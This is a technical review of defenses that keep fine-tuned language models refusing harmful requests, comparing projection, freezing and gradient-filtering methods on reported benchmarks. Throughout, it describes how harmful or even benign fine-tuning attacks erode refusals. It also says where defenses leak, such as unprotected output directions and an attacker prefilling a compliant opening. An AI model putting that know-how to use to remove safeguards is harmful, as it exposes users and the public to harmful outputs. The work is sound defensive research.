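# Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned Language Models: Constraining Updates During Training or Repairing Weights Afterwards

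## How fine-tuning weakens refusals, and the tools both remedies use

The developer of a large language model first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The result is the aligned model, the chat or instruct version that companies release or rent out. Customers often fine-tune this model, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own, such as support tickets, legal questions or maths problems. Fine-tuning tends to weaken the refusals, even when the customer's data contains nothing harmful.

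Researchers have developed two groups of methods to address this, one that limits how the weights can change during fine-tuning and another that corrects them afterwards. Many methods in both groups assume that refusal behavior depends on a limited set of directions in the weights or activations, called the safety subspace. These methods use the same few linear algebra tools to find and protect it.

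### A harmless dataset and a less safe model

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the standard demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, for one pass over Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers, using the officially recommended settings. Before and after training, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. The share of answers that fully carried out the harmful instruction rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another general instruction dataset, did somewhat less damage to both models.

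A deliberate attack has a much larger effect. After fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers 91.8% of the time. An attacker expects this, but a company building a homework helper probably doesn't know that its own fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped only in part. With 500 such examples added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave fully harmful answers 19.7% of the time, and using 1,000 didn't lower the rate further.

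Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. When they replaced the answers in the training data with answers that one of the models had written itself, most of the increase disappeared. This suggests that the main cause was the unfamiliar content or format of the data, rather than the mechanics of training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (September 2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reported that aligned models went from almost no harmful answers to as many as 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples.

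That figure is the top of a wide range. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on clean data from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, which raised its harmful rate only from 2.4% to 8.8%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes the loss on the same data as substantial for two newer models, though smaller than after harmful training. In one clear exception, GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service in 2025. They suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, which is plausible, but nobody outside the company can inspect the procedure.

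How fine-tuning changes the model internally is less settled. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained simple classifiers to recognize harmful material from an aligned model's internal activations, then applied the same classifiers after fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer, so the internal features had shifted. Guo and colleagues found that a refusal signal still builds up through the layers of a fine-tuned model, but a stronger signal towards compliance overrides it. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. The two results are compatible because a classifier trained before fine-tuning can fail on features that have shifted but not disappeared. If the refusal signal does survive, a repair after training can make use of it.

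### Updates, adapters, projectors and null spaces

At each layer, a language model holds the text it is processing as lists of numbers, its activations, and multiplies them by matrices of weights. Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a harmful prompt produces the activation (1, 1), which the layer maps to (4, 4), and later layers turn (4, 4) into a refusal.

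Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the update. Training every entry of ΔW is expensive for large matrices, so many users train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W and writes the update as a product BA of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. In the toy layer:

$$\Delta W = BA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

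This saves nothing for a 2-by-2 matrix, but for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A eight rows) needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins. Restricting the update does not by itself protect refusals. The update above moves the harmful prompt's output from (4, 4) to (4.4, 4.8), which may no longer lead to a refusal after the later layers process it.

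To protect the output, a method must first find out which directions matter. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into simple pieces ordered by strength. For the toy W:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 4\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

W stretches inputs along (1, 1) by its first singular value, 4, and inputs along (1, −1) by its second, 2. The strongest piece alone is the best single-piece approximation to W. The usual notation is W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ holds the singular values. Applied to a matrix of activations recorded on a set of prompts, the same operation finds the directions in which those activations are largest overall.

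A projector P keeps the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace and removes the rest. This one keeps the direction (1, −1):

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the component along (1, 1) turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) and (1, 1) into zero. In general, if the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one, UUᵀ projects a vector onto the space they span, and I − UUᵀ removes that projection from the vector, where I is the identity matrix.

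The null space consists of the input directions that a set of activations leaves unused. If every harmful prompt produced some multiple of (1, 1), the null space would be the line through (1, −1), and P would project onto it. Multiplying the update by P on the right confines it to that line:

$$\Delta W P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 \\ 0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applied to (1, 1), this gives exactly zero, so the harmful prompt still produces (4, 4), whatever training has put into ΔW. But the projection can also remove some of what the model learned for the task. For a task input of (1, 0), the original update shifted the output by (0.3, 0.6), and the projected one shifts it by a third of that. For a task input of (1, −1), the shift is unchanged. The more the task's activations overlap with those of harmful prompts, the less learning survives, and much of the argument over these methods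 is about that overlap.

Real activations are less tidy than this. If we add a second harmful prompt with activation (1.1, 0.9), the two activations span the whole plane, so no exact null space remains. But if X is the matrix with the two activations as its columns, the singular values of XXᵀ are about 4.01 and 0.01, so almost all the activity still lies along one line. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore builds its projector from the directions with small singular values. Updates along these directions have a negligible effect on how the model processes harmful prompts, but the effect is no longer exactly zero, and someone has to choose the cutoff for "small".

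It also matters which side of the update the projector multiplies. A projector on the right, as in GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, limits what the update can respond to, while one on the left, as in SaLoRA, limits what the update can produce. In the toy layer, PΔW still changes the harmful prompt's output, shifting it from (4, 4) to (3.8, 4.2), perpendicular to the original output.

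### The shared goal

Zhang and colleagues write the aim as a constrained problem. With D the task data, H a set of harmful prompts and f the model's response:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f_{W+\Delta W}; D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert f_{W+\Delta W}(x) - f_W(x)\rVert \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } x \in H$$

Zhang and colleagues minimize the error on the task while allowing responses to harmful prompts to change by no more than a small amount ε. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that the model's loss on examples of safe refusals rise by no more than ε. This permits changes that make refusals more reliable, which Zhang and colleagues' limit would restrict like any other change.

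Neither condition is easy to enforce directly, because H covers every harmful prompt anyone might write, while a method has a few hundred calibration prompts, or none. Confining or correcting the update with a safety subspace only approximates the constraint. It can fail because the subspace misses part of what produces refusals or because it includes directions that the task needs.

### Where the subspace comes from, and when a method applies it

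Methods differ in where they get their safety subspace and at what stage they use it. Papers in this field often blend these two choices when they classify methods, but it is clearer to consider the source first and then the stage. Kim and colleagues, for instance, group the freezing of safety-related neurons during training with repairs made after training.

One source is a difference between weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's, layer by layer, gives the alignment matrix V. This requires access to the base model but no harmful prompts. V contains everything that instruction and safety training changed, so it doesn't isolate safety. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses V to correct an adapter after it has been trained. *AsFT* (2025) uses an alignment direction during training and penalizes updates perpendicular to it. *SafeMERGE* (2025) compares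 layers with a similar subspace to decide which ones to merge with a safer model. RESTA, from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), adds a safety vector made by subtracting one set of weights from another.

Activations are a more direct source of these directions. They are collected by running calibration prompts through the aligned model and recording each layer's inputs or outputs. SaLoRA uses about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses, and GuardSpace uses 520 prompts for its projector. Kim and colleagues' WSR-Tune also takes its directions from activations, but it uses gradients to decide which weights to freeze.

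A gradient is the list of small weight changes that would alter a model's error fastest. A safety gradient, computed on examples of refusals, shows which changes would make the model more or less likely to refuse. SafeGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), compares the safety gradient with the task gradient at each training step and, where the two conflict, removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) applies safety gradients to a model after fine-tuning. Its main observation is that different refusal examples push the weights in almost the same few directions, so a single example can stand in for a batch.

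| Source of the safety subspace | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | AsFT | Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE, RESTA |
| Activations on harmful prompts | SaLoRA, GuardSpace, WSR-Tune (with a gradient mask), Preventing Safety Drift | HyperSafe (nearest fit) |
| Gradients | SafeGrad | Safety at One Shot |

Some methods fit this grid only loosely. *HyperSafe* (2026) reads a fine-tuned model's activations and generates a small add-on network to restore refusals. It leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so it repairs the system rather than the weights. RESTA adds a direction but does no projection. Still, the grid separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Evidence that activations locate refusals better than weight differences do would not show whether it is better to act during training or after it.

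### Measuring safety and task performance

Harmful rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer. Papers also call it harmful score or attack success rate, and they define "unsafe" differently, so the same rate in two papers may describe quite different models. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 against the provider's usage policy, and counted only answers graded 5. In GuardSpace's tests, a moderation classifier flags unsafe outputs. Kim and colleagues count any answer that does not begin with a stock refusal phrase as unsafe, and average the rate over plain prompts and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts rewritten to get past refusals). They then check the same answers with a model judge.

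Keyword judges and model judges can give different results on the same answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after one pass over Alpaca, Qi and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 44.6% using refusal keywords and 31.8% using GPT-4. When one prompt asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one concluding that the evidence shows no such link, but the keyword judge marked it harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. The keyword judge also counted an answer explaining how to smuggle drugs onto a flight as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal". After training on ten openly harmful examples, the keyword rate was lower than the GPT-4 rate, at 77.0% compared with 88.8%, so no fixed correction converts one measure into the other.

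Qi and colleagues checked GPT-4's grades against those of human raters. For mildly damaged models, where many answers neither refuse nor help, these grades deserve more weight than a keyword count. But even an accurate grade for compliance doesn't measure how harmful the answer is. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use at a family dinner. One produced a harmless remark about the economy and the other a string of abuse, but the benchmark recorded both as fulfilling the request. Scores also vary by chance. One model's score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the random seed changed.

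Task accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out examples of the task. For summaries, Hsu and colleagues instead measure word overlap with a reference text, and for open-ended chat they use a grade from GPT-4. A safety result means little without one of these scores, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful rate of zero.

Task accuracy after fine-tuning should also be compared with accuracy before it. Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 13.8% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning and 24.6% after ordinary LoRA training on clean data, according to Zhang and colleagues, so a defense that ends near 14% has protected refusals by preventing the model from learning the task. Gemma-2-9B-IT started at 77.2% and fell to 69.8% after LoRA training in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. On that model, a defense could beat ordinary fine-tuning on both accuracy and safety by barely letting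 the weights change.

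## The case for constraining updates during training

Supporters of constraining updates during training argue that preventing damage to a model's refusals removes the need to repair them later. They add that the constraint should reduce task performance only slightly, because a layer usually has many ways to produce the outputs a task needs, and training can find one that leaves refusals intact.

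In the toy layer, ordinary training shifted the output for a task input of (1, 0) by (0.3, 0.6), and projecting the finished update cut that shift to a third. With the projector in place from the start, the shortfall would show up as task error, and training would keep adjusting the adapter until the error was gone. It could end with this projected update:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.3 \\ 0.6 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

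The task input now gets its full shift, and (1, 1) still maps to zero, so the harmful prompt still produces (4, 4). But the entries are larger overall, and an input of (0, 1) now shifts by (−0.3, −0.6), whereas ordinary training shifted it by (0.1, 0.2). If the task's own input were (1, 1), training could not help, because the projector would block everything the adapter learned about that input.

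Li and colleagues, who developed SaLoRA, explain why unconstrained training tends to damage safety. The gradient for a layer's update equals GXᵀ, where X holds the task's activations and G is the gradient of the task error with respect to the layer's outputs. Training therefore changes how the layer responds to the directions in those activations. Earlier pruning studies found that harmless prompts also activate weights that matter for refusals, so training changes those weights too. Li and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the overlap between the gradient and the safety weights. The bound is proportional to the smallest singular value of G, so it is uninformative when that value is zero, but the argument doesn't really depend on the bound.

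They are less convincing when they argue that methods applied after training cannot fully restore safety because fine-tuning has already broken the model's ability to respond safely. The refusal signal that Guo and colleagues found in fine-tuned models suggests that at least some of the damage is reversible. The toy layer gives a better reason to constrain updates during training, since training there makes up for what the projector removes.

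Four methods apply the idea at different points. SaLoRA and GuardSpace project the adapter, WSR-Tune freezes selected coefficients, and SPF edits the gradient at each step. (*AsFT* is milder, since it penalizes unwanted directions without forbidding them.)

### Protecting a layer's outputs

SaLoRA puts a fixed matrix C on the output side of the adapter, so that the adapter contributes CBA instead of BA. Li and colleagues want this contribution to stay perpendicular to what the layer originally produced on harmful prompts. If X_h holds the activations for those prompts and B₀A₀ is the adapter before training, they want a small overlap between the change in the outputs, C(BA − B₀A₀)X_h, and the original outputs, WX_h. Nobody knows B and A in advance, so they use an inequality to separate the part that depends on training:

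$$\lVert (C(BA - B_0A_0)X_h)^\top WX_h \rVert \le \lVert (BA - B_0A_0)X_h \rVert \cdot \lVert C^\top WX_h \rVert$$

The last factor depends only on C and the aligned model. Making this factor small limits the overlap for an update of any given size. Setting C to zero would reduce it to zero but would also disable the adapter. Li and colleagues therefore require C to have the form I − UUᵀ, where U has a fixed number of columns. The factor is then smallest when the columns of U are the strongest output directions in WX_h. They compute these directions with SVD and keep the top 32.

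The calibration data is 70% of AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, with each instruction paired with a refusal. X_h therefore covers the text of the refusals as well as the prompts. The main safety tests use the other 30% of AdvBench, so they measure how SaLoRA handles new prompts similar to the calibration prompts.

Because UᵀC is zero, the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output in the 32 protected directions for any input, including harmful prompts that nobody collected. But a layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat has 4,096 output directions, and the other 4,064 remain open. In the toy layer, the output-side projector still let the harmful prompt's output move from (4, 4) to (3.8, 4.2). Later layers use the whole output, so an adapter could still override the refusal signal with a stronger one towards compliance, as Guo and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning does. Changes in the open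 directions also alter the next layer's inputs, which changes what its frozen weights add to its own protected directions.

There is some evidence that the internal features survive fine-tuning with SaLoRA. When Li and colleagues repeated their classifier test on a model fine-tuned this way, the classifiers were about as accurate as on the original model, so harmful material was still recognizable. The test doesn't measure whether the model still acts on what it recognizes.

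The claim that training can work around the constraint fares less well, at least at first. The matrix C filters the gradient that reaches the adapter as well as the adapter's output, and Li and colleagues found that this makes training harder. They compensate with a special starting point:

1. They run examples from the new task through the model and find the 32 strongest output directions for that task.
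2. They take the strongest singular pieces of W, project them onto those directions, and split the result into starting values for B and A.
3. They subtract CBA from the frozen weights, so that the model behaves exactly as before when training begins.

When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on a set of commonsense questions, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA if it used LoRA's usual start and better if it used the special start. With the special start, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% over eight commonsense tests at rank 16, against 59.2% for plain LoRA. At rank 64, the averages were 65.7% and 62.8%.

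Most of SaLoRA's gain over LoRA probably comes from its better starting point, which offsets the safety constraint's harm to learning, so the gain doesn't show that the constraint improves learning. PiSSA, an adapter method with no safety component, also starts from the strongest singular pieces of W, and it averaged 61.2% and 65.9% at the same two ranks. SaLoRA has also been hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their comparisons because it performed worse than every other baseline in their own runs, and in most of Kim and colleagues' tests it let through more jailbreaks than plain LoRA.

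### Protecting a layer's response to harmful inputs

GuardSpace puts its projector on the input side, which allows a stronger promise about a narrower set of prompts. Let X hold the activations that enter a layer when the aligned model reads the calibration prompts, with one column per token. For any direction q of length one, the quantity

$$q^\top XX^\top q = \lVert X^\top q \rVert^2$$

is the total squared activity of those tokens along q. If q is an eigenvector of XXᵀ, this quantity is its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that no calibration token has any component along q.

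Zhang and colleagues collect all such eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix Q̂ and set P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ. Since Q̂ᵀX is zero, PX is zero as well. GuardSpace, like SaLoRA, starts its adapter from nonzero values B₀ and A₀, so it subtracts their contribution from the frozen weights: W′ = W − B₀A₀P. After training has changed the adapter to B and A, the layer's output on the calibration activations is

$$(W' + BAP)X = WX - B_0A_0PX + BAPX = WX$$

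The equality holds whatever values B and A take after training. It also holds across the network, because the first layer receives the same inputs as before and gives the same outputs, so the next layer receives exactly the activations recorded for it, and so on for every later layer. If every projector were exact, the fine-tuned model would process each calibration prompt just as the aligned model did and would give the same probabilities for the first token of its answer.

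The projector is also part of the layer's computation, so the result holds for any optimizer, learning rate or training data. An attacker who filled the dataset with harmful examples could not break this result without removing the projector.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The algebra works only if some directions are absent from the calibration tokens' activations, and there may be none. Inputs to the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat have 4,096 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues build their projector from 520 prompts, which would supply 4,160 activation vectors at only eight tokens each. Some of these vectors repeat, because prompts with the same opening words have identical activations until the wording diverges, and because an activation in the first layer depends only on the token. But 4,096 linearly independent vectors span the space, and 520 prompts of ordinary length should provide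 that many in most layers.

In that case XXᵀ has no zero eigenvalues, P is the zero matrix, and the adapter cannot learn anything. GuardSpace adapters do learn, so the implementation must be treating small eigenvalues as zero. The method description says to keep eigenvectors whose eigenvalues "are zero", while the overview diagram labels those eigenvalues "≈ 0". Neither gives a numerical cutoff, although the cutoff determines how much the adapter can change to learn the task and how much the outputs on harmful prompts can change.

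Once the projector keeps directions with small eigenvalues λᵢ, the equality becomes a bound on the change in the outputs:

$$\lVert (BA - B_0A_0)PX \rVert_F \le \lVert BA - B_0A_0 \rVert_2 \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i}$$

The left side measures the total change over all calibration tokens. The first factor on the right is the largest change that training has made to the adapter's effect in any direction, and the square root measures the leftover activity in the directions that P keeps. Unlike the exact version, this one depends on the size of the trained update.

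For the toy layer's two harmful prompts, (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9), the weakest direction is roughly (0.67, −0.74), with an eigenvalue of about 0.01. Suppose training is confined to this direction and again learns to shift the output for (1, 0) by (0.3, 0.6). The output for (1, 1) then moves from (4, 4) to about (3.97, 3.94). Unconstrained training moved it to (4.4, 4.8), so the protection is still good. But if the task required a shift ten times as large, the harmful prompt's output would also move ten times as far. This is a real weakness of the approximate version, because learning around the constraint tends to need larger updates. The small changes also alter the inputs to later layers, which then no longer match the recorded ones.

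The amount of leftover activity depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. Kim and colleagues plotted them for Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful prompts with refusals and found that they fell steeply, with most of the activity in a small share of the directions. This makes an approximate null space reasonable, even where an exact one doesn't exist.

The equality does not cover prompts outside the calibration set. To test these, Zhang and colleagues gave 180 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, another public dataset, to Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and measured how far the internal representations moved. The average distance was 9.71 with plain LoRA and 1.74 with GuardSpace. The protection clearly extends beyond the calibration prompts, but it is partial, since the representations still moved.

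Harmful response rates show the same pattern. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions, the rate was 15.2% for the original model, 18.8% after GuardSpace and 59.1% after plain LoRA. On ToxiGen, which contains prompts about minority groups, the corresponding rates were 0.7%, 2.3% and 34.8%. On a third benchmark, OR-Bench, the rate after GuardSpace was slightly lower than the original model's.

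Protection seems to depend on whether the calibration prompts cover the main directions that harmful requests use, and a couple of hundred prompts appear to be enough for these tests. With 120 prompts, the harmful rate after GSM8K training was 24.8%. With 220 it fell to 4.4%, and it stayed between 3.6% and 5.2% up to 520. The smallest set gave the worst protection even though it is the most likely to leave an exact null space, since 120 prompts would need an average of 35 tokens each to supply 4,096 vectors. Task accuracy barely changed between 120 and 520 prompts (28.2% and 28.0%), which also fits a projector that removes a limited number of strong directions, because an exact null space would have kept shrinking as the number of prompts grew.

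The choice of prompts mattered less than their number. Zhang and colleagues built projectors from AdvBench, OR-Bench, RealToxicityPrompts and an equal mixture of the three, and found only small differences among them. AdvBench gave the highest task accuracy and RealToxicityPrompts the lowest harmful rate.

Another gap is that GuardSpace records activations only while the model reads harmful prompts, so X does not include the activations produced by each new token of an answer. Even an exact projector would therefore protect only the first token of the reply. That may still help a lot, because an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. It helps less against an attacker who supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. SaLoRA and WSR-Tune include refusals in their calibration data, which covers the wording of typical refusals but not the middle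 of a harmful answer.

### Which part of GuardSpace does the work

GuardSpace combines the projector with a method for initializing the adapter. Zhang and colleagues multiply W by XXᵀ, which amplifies the layer's response to the directions that harmful prompts use, and apply SVD to the product. They then multiply by the inverse of XXᵀ to recover W as a sum of pieces, ordered by how much they contribute on harmful prompts. The 128 pieces that contribute least become the trainable adapter, and the rest stay frozen.

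The projector requires XXᵀ to have zero eigenvalues, but the starting point requires its inverse, which doesn't exist if any eigenvalue is zero. When the inversion fails, Zhang and colleagues add a small positive amount to the diagonal and repeat until it works. By default, they also use different prompts for the two halves of the method, AdvBench for the starting point and RealToxicityPrompts for the projector. This is workable, but the same small eigenvalues count as zero for the projector and as positive for the starting point.

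They removed each half in turn to see what it contributes. Each training set had 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. AGNEWS is a news classification task.

| Harmful rate / task accuracy (%) | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, AGNEWS | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, AGNEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 56.0 / 23.8 | 17.6 / 64.7 | 60.0 / 40.6 | 54.8 / 87.1 |
| Projector only | 5.2 / 26.2 | 6.0 / 67.3 | 14.8 / 43.6 | 16.4 / 86.6 |
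| Special start only | 52.0 / 28.6 | 58.8 / 91.7 | 61.6 / 50.8 | 57.6 / 90.2 |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6 / 28.0 | 2.4 / 85.6 | 12.4 / 49.0 | 11.6 / 88.3 |

The projector accounts for almost all of the safety. Removing it raises the harmful rate for Llama-2 on GSM8K from 3.6% to 52%, and the other three columns show similar jumps. Removing only the special start raises the rate to 5.2%. Every harmful rate in the table is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests 250 test prompts, so the difference between 3.6% and 5.2% would be four answers. The special start lowers the harmful rate in all four columns when the projector is present, so it may well help a little.

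It mainly improves task accuracy. Adding it to the projector raised accuracy by 1.8 points for Llama-2 on GSM8K, 5.4 for Mistral on GSM8K and 1.7 for Mistral on AGNEWS. The reported 18-point gain for Llama-2 on AGNEWS is less certain. The same column lists plain LoRA at 64.7% accuracy, but the paper's main results list it at 84.3%. The lower figure matches the untuned model's accuracy in an earlier version of the paper, so it is probably a copying error, and the 67.3% beneath it may also be unreliable.

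The table also shows that the constraint reduced accuracy. With the special start in both cases, adding the projector lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Llama-2 on GSM8K, by 1.8 and 1.9 for Mistral, and by 6.1 for Llama-2 on AGNEWS. So the models could still mostly learn the task under the constraint. Comparisons with the plain LoRA row are harder to interpret because that baseline uses adapters of rank 8 and the full method uses rank 128.

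Refusals evidently don't depend on the 128 pieces that Zhang and colleagues call "safety-irrelevant". When the researchers deleted up to 1,024 of the weakest pieces without any training, attack success on HEx-PHI stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%. But training them can still weaken refusals. On AGNEWS, the special start without the projector left Llama-2 with a harmful rate of 58.8%, more than three times that of plain LoRA.

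The size of the adapter matters for a similar reason. The rate of harmful responses stayed low when the adapter had between 128 and 512 pieces, and jumped at 1,024. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the largest adapter had begun to damage safety-relevant structure, but this fits poorly with their own deletion test, in which removing 1,024 pieces did little harm. A larger adapter may instead have more capacity to change the outputs for prompts that the projector covers imperfectly.

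Zhang and colleagues also tested whether any restriction on the update would have done as well. Over ten epochs (passes through the training data), attack success on HEx-PHI stayed near its lowest level with the null-space projector. Without a projector, it rose above 20% after the seventh epoch. With a random projector, nearly every attack succeeded from the start. This rules out that GuardSpace works just by giving the adapter less freedom. The random projector's result is strange, however. A random projector should leave the starting model unchanged and then restrict training, so it would be expected to do about as well as no projector or slightly better. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why it did so much worse. Until someone does, the comparison with no projector is more informative.

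### Freezing coefficients in a rotated layer

GuardSpace treats each input direction as either protected or free. WSR-Tune makes a finer choice, deciding separately for each output of a layer which input directions to protect. In its main form it also trains the full weight matrices, with no adapter. Kim and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run harmful prompts with refusals through the aligned model, record the inputs H to each layer, and compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. These become the columns of a matrix U, strongest first.
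2. They rewrite the layer's weights as W̃ = WU. Since W = W̃Uᵀ, the layer still computes exactly the same function.
3. They compute the gradient of the error on the refusals with respect to every entry of W̃, and add up its absolute values over the safety examples.
4. In each layer they freeze the 10% of entries with the largest totals, and train the others on the new task.

For the toy layer, the harmful direction (1, 1) comes first and (1, −1) second. After scaling both to length one, the rewritten weights are

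$$\tilde W = WU = \begin{pmatrix} 2.83 & 1.41 \\ 2.83 & -1.41 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column holds the layer's response to the harmful direction, with one entry per output. Freezing the whole column would force ΔW to map (1, 1) to zero, the same constraint GuardSpace imposes. Freezing only the top entry would hold the first output at 4 and let the second change. In general, freezing the entry in row i and column j means output i must keep its original response to direction uⱼ, while its responses to all other directions may change.

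Because of this flexibility, WSR-Tune does not guarantee that the output for any prompt will stay the same, even for prompts used in calibration. At the 10% setting, about 96% of the columns contain both frozen and trainable entries, so training can alter at least part of the layer's response to almost every direction. The method relies on gradients to identify the entries that matter. A gradient describes the effect of small changes around the starting weights, and Kim and colleagues compute it only once, before training, so the ranking could become outdated as the weights change.

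The results are good anyway. The following figures are for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K, with harmful rates averaged over plain and jailbreak prompts.

| Share of entries frozen | Harmful rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary full fine-tuning) | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| 1% | 6.8 | 38.8 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 39.0 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 38.4 |
| 30% | 8.1 | 40.4 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 37.8 |

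Freezing half of the entries lowers accuracy by only 3.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which is probably the clearest support here for the claim that a model can learn a task under a constraint. More surprisingly, freezing 1% protects refusals about as well as freezing 10%. Perhaps a very small set of entries provides most of the protection, but the rotation could also contribute. Kim and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimizer that scales the step for each entry separately, so rotating the weights changes the course of training even if nothing is frozen. Their component ablation has no run with the rotation alone, but freezing high-gradient weights without rotating them lowers the harmful rate to 9.2%, so freezing clearly helps on its own.

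Small differences between these runs probably mean little. All training used a single random seed, and the harmful rate varies without an obvious pattern as the settings change. The rate was 6.1% when U was built from a quarter of the safety examples, 8.8% with half of them, and 6.9% with all of them. Also rotating each layer's outputs with a random matrix, which carries no safety information, gave 8.2%. Variation of about two points seems normal for this setup, and the drop from 20.8% is much larger than that. The gradient scores also need little data, since a tenth of the examples gave 7.0%.

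When BeaverTails replaced the original safety dataset for both the rotation and the scores, the method still had a lower harmful rate than ordinary fine-tuning in the same setting (7.2% against 19.2%). Reducing the rotation data raised the harmful rate more than it had with the original dataset, to 10.4% with half the examples and 9.2% with a quarter.

Kim and colleagues also adapted the method to LoRA, where the same problem arises as in SaLoRA and GuardSpace. An ordinary adapter starts from a zero update, so it contains none of the aligned model's behavior, and freezing parts of it protects nothing. They therefore move the largest singular components of W into the adapter, as PiSSA does, rotate the input-side factor A, and freeze 30% of the entries in each factor. The protection is looser than in the full version because freezing an entry of A doesn't fix any coefficient of the product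 BA while B can still change. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the LoRA version still reduced the harmful rate after GSM8K training from 25.9% to 7.4%, but it lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 33.5%.

### Filtering the gradient at each step

The methods so far decide what to protect before training and block changes to it, whether those changes would weaken refusals or strengthen them. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a more selective method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which removes only the parts of the task gradient that conflict with safety.

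In the simplest case, there is only one safety direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with a safety gradient of (0, 1) and a task gradient of (3, −2). Training moves against the task gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the step is (−0.3, 0.2). To a first approximation, this lowers the task error by 1.3 and raises the error on refusals by 0.2. Because the two gradients partly oppose each other, the rule removes the conflicting component of the task gradient and leaves (3, 0). The step becomes (−0.3, 0), which lowers the task error by 0.9 and leaves the refusal error unchanged. If the task gradient were (3, 2) instead, the step would lower both errors, and the rule would leave it as it is.

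SafeGrad applies much the same test to the safety gradient as a whole. SPF uses a low-rank subspace of safety gradients, based on three observations about aligned models. First, safety gradients occupy only a few directions, whereas task gradients spread over many. Second, the two often point in opposing directions, which would explain why harmless training weakens refusals. Third, a single safety example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction.

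If these observations hold generally, SPF is an attractive constraint. Removing a few directions from a gradient that spreads over many should barely affect task performance, and SPF needs only one example, while SaLoRA and GuardSpace use several hundred prompts. *Safety at One Shot* supports the first and last observations with measurements on several models, but it shares several researchers with the SPF paper, so this is not independent confirmation. Finding one dominant direction is also easier than finding every direction that matters, and a refusal to write malware may depend on directions that a general example misses.

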